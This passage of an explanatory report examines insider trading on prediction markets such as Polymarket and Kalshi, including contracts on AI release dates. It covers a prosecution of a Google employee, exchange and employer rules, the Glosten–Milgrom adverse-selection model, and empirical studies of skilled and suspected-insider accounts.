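The exchanges also have a stake in the argument, because if their contracts are swaps, they have a basis for claiming that federal law protects them from state gambling rules. Spagnuolo's defence therefore depends on an argument that would hurt Polymarket's business if courts widely accepted it. *Polymarket Loses Bid To Block Mich. Gambling Enforcement* (Capriel, 2026) reports that in March a federal judge in Michigan found "no logical way" to treat sports contracts as swaps.

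**The trading was outside the United States.** Spagnuolo is an Italian citizen who traded from Zurich on Polymarket's international exchange, which bars US customers. The Act reaches foreign conduct only if it has a "direct and significant connection" with US commerce, or an effect on it. *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* (Goldstein, Murphy and Benjamin, 2026) compares his case with that of Phillips, a British hedge-fund manager who manipulated a currency to trigger an option. An appeals court upheld Phillips's conviction largely because a US bank, Morgan Stanley, had to pay $20 million.

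Prosecutors have not identified a US trader on the other side of Spagnuolo's bets, but they allege that a team based mainly in New York chose which contracts Polymarket would list, and that some of the computers validating its trades were in the US. The trial court in the Phillips case found that the location of servers was not enough for US law to apply. Goldstein and colleagues think the best argument for applying it may be the harm to Google itself, though no court has tested this. An employee who bets from San Francisco would find it much harder to claim that US law does not apply.

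The argument that the data had no commercial value to Google is aimed at the wire-fraud charge, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property. In 2025 an appeals court vacated the conviction of Nathaniel Chastain, a former employee of OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles. He had bought items he knew the company was about to feature on its homepage. The court held that confidential business information counts as property only if it has independent economic value to the business. Sidley sees the Spagnuolo complaint as written to meet that test, since the complaint describes Year in Search as a campaign that earns Google advertising revenue and loses value if the results leak.

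An AI company could probably make a stronger case that its launch date was valuable if the press had not already reported it, since a rival that learned a secret date could bring forward its own release.

The defence needs more than one of these arguments to work. Winning the argument about swaps would remove the charge under the Commodity Exchange Act but not the wire fraud charge, which does not depend on the definition of a swap. If the defence won only on commercial value, the wire fraud charge would fall and the Commodity Exchange Act charge would remain. That would also undermine the money-laundering charge, which concerns the proceeds of the alleged wire fraud.

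The court appears not to have ruled on Spagnuolo's motion by early December. At a hearing in October, the judge in the soldier's case seemed sceptical of the swap argument (Fisher 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*), but that question remained for the trial (Tupikova 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). A decision in the soldier's case would not bind the judge in Spagnuolo's, although both are in the same federal district.

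### What exchanges and employers forbid

Trading on inside information can break an exchange's rules or get someone fired even if the courts decide it isn't a crime. In March 2026 Polymarket published rules against trading on stolen confidential information or illegal tips, and against trading by people who can influence the outcome. The last rule matters for release-date contracts because an executive who can delay a launch by a day can decide which traders get paid.

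Kalshi's rulebook also bans trading on material nonpublic information, and the exchange checks its customers' identities. In February 2026 it announced that it had fined an editor for the YouTube star MrBeast about $20,000 and suspended him for two years over bets on his employer's videos. Sidley reported in June that a leading prediction market platform would require some users to verify their employer before trading in markets with a high risk of insider trading. Such a check could stop an OpenAI engineer from betting on GPT releases in her own name, but it wouldn't stop a friend from betting on information she shared.

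OpenAI told Wired that its policies prohibit employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. According to prosecutors, Spagnuolo had certified that he understood Google's confidentiality and ethics policies, and the internal tool he used displayed a "Google Confidential" banner. Google has since placed him on leave. The Information reported in December 2025 that more companies were extending their bans on insider stock trading to prediction markets. Debevoise advises companies to name product launches and platform rankings explicitly as confidential. Employees of Anthropic or any other lab who owe it a duty of confidentiality could face a misappropriation charge even if its policy doesn't mention prediction markets.

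Kalshi argues that insiders are easier to catch when they trade on a transparent, regulated exchange. This is plausible because an exchange that knows a winning trader's name can ask where she works, whereas a private bet between friends leaves no such record. The public can't see those names, though the exchange and its regulator can. On Polymarket's international exchange, anyone can inspect the trades, but the wallets aren't labeled with their owners' names.

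The AlphaRaccoon case shows the value of both public trading data and internal company records. Strangers online noticed the account's bets in public data months before prosecutors announced charges. But to show in the complaint what Spagnuolo had looked at before he traded, prosecutors needed Google's internal records, which exchanges and outside researchers normally can't see.

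## Does insider trading make the forecasts better or worse?

An engineer who bets on her company's launch next week can improve the forecast while betraying her employer. The legal scholar Henry Manne defended such trades on the stock market in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. He argued that if someone who knows a company has found oil buys its shares, the price rises towards the level it would reach if everyone knew, so investors who rely on the price make better decisions before the news is public. He also thought the profits were a good way to reward people who create something valuable inside a company. This argument applies poorly to prediction markets, because an engineer can earn as much by betting on a delay as on a launch.

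The economist Robin Hanson, who has promoted prediction markets for nearly 40 years, applies the first argument to them. In Roytburg's *Kalshi and Polymarket are racing to ban insider trading* (2026), he said of insiders, "You want them trading," and added, "You want the most accurate prices." Polymarket's Shayne Coplan made a similar argument at an Axios conference, saying that people working on something know when it will come and that Polymarket "creates this financial incentive for people to go and divulge the information", according to Edelstein's *Coin Flips That Already Landed* (2026). Polymarket's March 2026 rules forbid some of this trading. The New York Times has called the company's statements on misconduct "sometimes contradictory", in a passage reproduced in the Berkman Klein Center's *Dozens of Polymarket Bets Show Signs of Insider Trading, The Times Finds* (2026).

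A Kalshi contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the 2026 Super Bowl worked the way Hanson and Coplan describe. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) recount in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* that Bezos's stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event, and fraternity members bet on "No". The price of "Yes" fell from about 70 cents to 30, and the contract resolved to "No". The trades gave a better forecast to anyone watching the price, including people who hadn't heard the gossip.

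### What the other traders pay

The fraternity won its money from other traders. The usual objection to insider trading is that ordinary traders and market makers keep losing to people who know more, which economists call adverse selection, and eventually leave the market. A market maker offers to buy at one price, the bid, and to sell at a higher one, the ask.

Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom modelled the problem in 1985. In a simple version, a contract has a 50% chance of paying $1. A share m of traders knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. The market maker can't tell the two groups apart, and competition with other market makers leads her to set prices at which she just breaks even.

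Suppose m is 0.1, so that 10 of every 100 traders know the answer. If the answer is "Yes", those 10 buy, along with half of the other 90, which makes 55 buyers. If the answer is "No", only the 45 guessers buy. An order to buy therefore means a 55% chance of "Yes", and the market maker must charge 55 cents. In general:

ask = P(Yes | buy) = (1 + m) / 2

bid = P(Yes | sell) = (1 − m) / 2

The gap between the bid and the ask, called the spread, equals m, the share of traders who are insiders. The spread is 10 cents when 10% of traders are insiders and 40 cents (a bid of 30 and an ask of 70) when 40% are.

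A single trade adds information to the price even though nobody knows who made it. After a purchase, the market maker's estimate of the chance of "Yes" equals the ask price, and she sets her next prices around it. Each purchase multiplies the odds by (1 + m) / (1 − m). When m is 0.1, ten more purchases than sales raise the price from 50 cents to 88, but when m is 0.4, a surplus of three raises it from 50 cents to 93.

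A professional bettor called Porter told Edelstein that insiders don't harm people who bet blindly, since those people land on the insider's side half the time. He is right about how often that happens, but he leaves out the price they pay. In the model, a blind buyer pays 55 cents for a contract worth 50 on average when m = 0.1, and 70 cents when m = 0.4.

A wide spread can also make the forecast worse. Suppose a trader studies a company's app updates and concludes that a launch has a 65% chance. She would expect to gain 10 cents by buying at 55 cents, but to lose 5 cents by buying at 70. If the presence of many insiders widens the spread so that the lowest asking price is 70, she doesn't trade, and the price doesn't reflect her research.

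The model leaves out much of what real traders do. Its uninformed traders never quit, its insiders trade one contract at a time without trying to hide, and its market maker knows how many insiders there are. Real insiders can buy slowly to keep the price low, and real amateurs can quit. Bernard Marantelli, a professional gambler, told Edelstein that "the market died" in British betting on live tennis and horse races because amateurs watching delayed pictures lost so heavily that they quit.

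To address adverse selection, Hanson (2007) suggested in *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets* that well-informed traders announce their trades in advance, perhaps by an hour, so that everyone else could adjust first. He also argued that a market needs only a few informed people to produce a useful price. In Roytburg's article, he gives amateurs the poker player's advice to leave the table if they can't spot the fool, because they are the fool.

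If the amateurs all took that advice, though, the insiders would have nobody to win money from. A sponsor could pay them instead. Hanson designed an automated market maker, the logarithmic market scoring rule, that always offers a price and whose losses can't exceed a limit set in advance. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that markets run this way forecast more accurately than markets that match traders' own orders, especially on questions with little trading. Polymarket and Kalshi mostly match traders' own orders.

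Amateurs have not left Kalshi, according to Bartlett and O'Hara's study of 41.6 million trades. They compared contracts about a specific company or person, which would include most AI contracts, with contracts on things like inflation or share indices. Trades moved prices more in the first group, and the moves mostly lasted, which suggests that some traders had information that others lacked. Yet spreads were only modestly wider in that group, and market makers earned 1.91 cents per contract there, compared with 0.82 cents in the second group.

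The money came from optimistic amateurs who overpaid for "Yes". Market makers won an average of 16.34 cents on 63.4% of contracts about companies and people, and lost an average of 23.13 cents on the rest. The amateurs' overpayments therefore cover the market makers' losses to better-informed traders and keep the market open. They also make the forecasts worse, because "Yes" on these contracts was overpriced at every price level. Bartlett and O'Hara can't say how many of the informed traders were insiders and how many had done good research.

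### Employers, secrets and outcomes

Hanson accepts that insiders can harm the organisations they work for. He thinks an organisation may use contracts to protect its secrets, but that the law goes too far when it covers everyone who has promised to keep a secret. On that view, OpenAI could dismiss its employee, but prosecutors usually wouldn't be involved. He argues that if a law bars government employees from betting on what they know, the same logic would bar them from talking to reporters.

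The comparison between insider trading and leaking to a reporter has some force, since both reveal things the public may want to know. But a reporter can check a story and withhold a dangerous detail, and usually doesn't pay the source. A trader whose bets reveal information by moving the price earns more when the public knows less, so she has a reason to keep the information secret until she has finished buying.

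Other traders can spread the secret further by copying an insider's bets. ACDC, an anti-corruption research group, found that large traders and bots copied suspected insiders around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. In *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security*, ACDC's director, David Szakonyi, pointed out that foreign intelligence agencies can watch the same trades. Copying spreads the insider's information, which improves the forecast but harms secrecy. In a market on an AI launch, the likely observer is a rival company, and a leak would usually do far less damage.

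Copying insiders can also distort prices. In *Guessing Games*, the economist Rajiv Sethi describes how a trader could imitate an insider's trading pattern, wait for copycats to push the price up, and sell to them from a different wallet. The price would then have risen because traders wrongly believed an insider was present.

An insider may also be able to change the event. During New York's mayoral race, the financier Bill Ackman suggested that Eric Adams bet on Andrew Cuomo before dropping out, which would have improved Cuomo's odds. Adams did drop out, though The American Prospect notes there is no evidence he made the bet, and Cuomo lost. At an AI company, a manager who had bet against a launch by 30 June could ask for one more day of testing and push the launch past the deadline. The market price would then look like an accurate forecast, even though the bet had caused the delay.

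According to Webull's *Polymarket Founder Says Insider Trading Fears Are 'Outlandish And Baseless'*, Coplan dismissed fears of game-fixing and insider trading raised by a Harvard law professor as "outlandish and baseless". He said a basketball market might carry only $200,000, which is little compared with the sums at stake in oil or shares. That is a fair answer for a chief executive, who has far more to lose from a bad launch than she could win on Polymarket, but a weaker one for a junior employee who could delay a launch by a day and would consider $20,000 a lot of money.

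In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance research institute, Macey and Enriques propose letting people trade if they obtained their information lawfully, but stopping exchanges from listing contracts that give traders an incentive to corrupt the outcome. Applied strictly, this could rule out many contracts on release dates but allow those on which model ranks first, because no single company controls that outcome.

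### What the trading records show

Gómez-Cram and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study of who makes Polymarket's prices accurate, examining 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion of trading from 2023 to 2025. They attribute most price discovery to the 3.14% of accounts they call skilled winners. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes how Gómez-Cram and colleagues identified these accounts.

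For each account, the researchers kept the events, contracts, amounts, prices and times of its trades, but chose at random whether it had bought or sold in each event. They did this 10,000 times, and counted the account as skilled if fewer than 5% of the random versions made at least as much profit as the real account.

Suppose an account made ten equal bets at 50 cents, each on a different event. If it won nine, random choices would do as well only about 1% of the time, so the account passes. If it won seven, random choices would do as well 17% of the time, so the account counts as lucky.

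Up to one account in twenty could pass a 5% cutoff by luck alone, so the 3.14% does not by itself prove skill. The better evidence is that 44% of the skilled accounts passed again on a separate set of events, compared with about 10% for mutual-fund managers.

Passing the test doesn't prove that someone is an insider. An engineer who sees launch plans can pass, but so can a basketball fan who reads injury reports quickly. The test also misses anyone who bets on only one event, because half of the random versions choose the same side as the real account and do equally well, however much the account won.

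Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore used a separate rule to look for insiders. It flags an account opened in the seven days before an event that traded only in that event, staked at least $1,000, made at least $1,000 and then stopped trading. The rule flagged 1,950 accounts, with an average profit of about $15,000 and a total of about $29 million. Some probably belonged to newcomers who placed one lucky bet during a big news story.

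The flagged accounts' trades predicted both the next price change and the final outcome. The selection method partly explains the second result, because an account had to make a profit to be flagged, so most had to be on the winning side. Their trading did not significantly reduce the gap between price and outcome, but with so few accounts spread over so many markets, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

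Insiders may also often trade too late, or too little, to tell the public much. According to Mitts and Ofir, one suspected insider in the Iran market first bought 71 minutes before the news broke, when the price implied only a 17% chance of a strike.

According to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, the researchers concluded that suspected insiders were too concentrated in isolated events to explain the accuracy of the whole platform. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible result from $67 billion of Polymarket trading in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* The top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of the profits, mostly by posting offers and waiting for others to accept them. A close look at the biggest winners suggested that insider trading was unlikely to explain their success.

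These results are evidence against the claim that prediction markets as a whole need insiders to be accurate, but they tell us less about AI contracts. Sports, politics and crypto made up about 90% of the volume that Gómez-Cram and colleagues studied, and few people can know a basketball result in advance. Insiders are more likely to know a launch date in advance, so they could matter far more in contracts on launches. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found that signs of insider trading were disproportionately common in political contracts whose outcome a group of insiders decides.

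### How much of the price move came before the news

Another approach is to look at the price and ignore the accounts. Nechepurenko (2026), in *ForesightFlow*, proposed an Information Leakage Score:

score = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract opens at 20 cents, trades at 60 just before the news and pays $1, the score is (0.60 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.5, meaning half of the total price move came before the news was public. The score doesn't identify the cause of that early movement, which may not have been insider trading.

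The score is hard to use on contracts with a deadline, which include most contracts on AI releases. Their prices tend to fall with each day the event doesn't happen. A contract that opens at 60 cents, drifts down to 20 and then pays $1 scores −1, even if every trader behaved sensibly. Nechepurenko devised a correction for this drift, but it explained the negative scores for only some kinds of event.

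In *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, Nechepurenko (2026) tried the method on 12,708 Polymarket contracts about military, regulatory and corporate events. He could compute a score for only 88 of them, and only 12 of those scores stayed reasonably stable when he shifted the assumed time of the news. A second attempt to date a sample of the events gave the same day as the first only 57.8% of the time.

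He also had a list of 32 contracts from publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading. Fourteen were worded too ambiguously to classify, because it was unclear what would count as a "strike" or "custody". Only one of the 32, a contract on US approval of bitcoin funds, produced a usable score. That score was 0.012, which means almost none of the price move came early.

AI releases would pose the same difficulty. If a company shows a model on Monday, opens a waitlist on Wednesday and gives everyone access on Friday, a researcher must choose which day counts as the news before measuring how much leaked.

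### Next week's launch and the next decade

Even a real gain in accuracy may last only a few days. Suppose a contract on a model's release by a certain date trades at 40 cents for 90 days and then pays $1. The squared error of the forecast is (1 − 0.40)² = 0.36 throughout. If an employee instead buys two days before the end and pushes the price to 95 cents, the error for those two days falls almost to zero, but the 90-day average falls only from 0.360 to 0.352.

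If fear of insiders had kept careful forecasters away, and the price had stood at 39 cents instead of 40 for the first 88 days, the lost accuracy would have outweighed that gain. This comparison counts every day equally, but a customer deciding this week whether to wait for the new model would get most of the benefit from those last two days. An employee who bought 30 days ahead would improve the forecast much more, cutting the average error to about 0.241, but she would also run a greater risk that the launch slipped.

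An insider's knowledge helps much less with distant questions, such as whether an AI system will be able to run a company by 2035, than with launch dates. She may have seen unreleased results that improve her guess about the next year, but nobody has a schedule for 2035. A bet that takes years to pay also ties up money that she could use elsewhere. If insiders make launch-date prices more accurate, that is little evidence that prices for distant milestones are reliable.

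None of these studies compares the accuracy of AI contracts with and without suspected insiders. Such a comparison would be difficult because people tend to suspect insiders after a price has moved in the right direction, so the suspicious contracts would tend to look accurate even if no insider had traded them. Researchers could run a fairer test by choosing the contracts in advance and recording every price at fixed times, such as 30 and 7 days before each deadline. They could then compare contracts from before and after a company started enforcing a betting ban.

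Such a test could use Metaculus, where nobody stakes money, as a comparison. An AI-company employee has little to gain by revealing a launch date there, so Metaculus forecasts probably miss some late information, unless users copy it from Polymarket's prices. Hanson warned in a 2007 paper that markets without real money work only on topics that people enjoy forecasting for other reasons, but AI seems to be one of those topics. A forecaster who spends a month on a Metaculus question about 2035 also doesn't have to worry about losing money to an insider.
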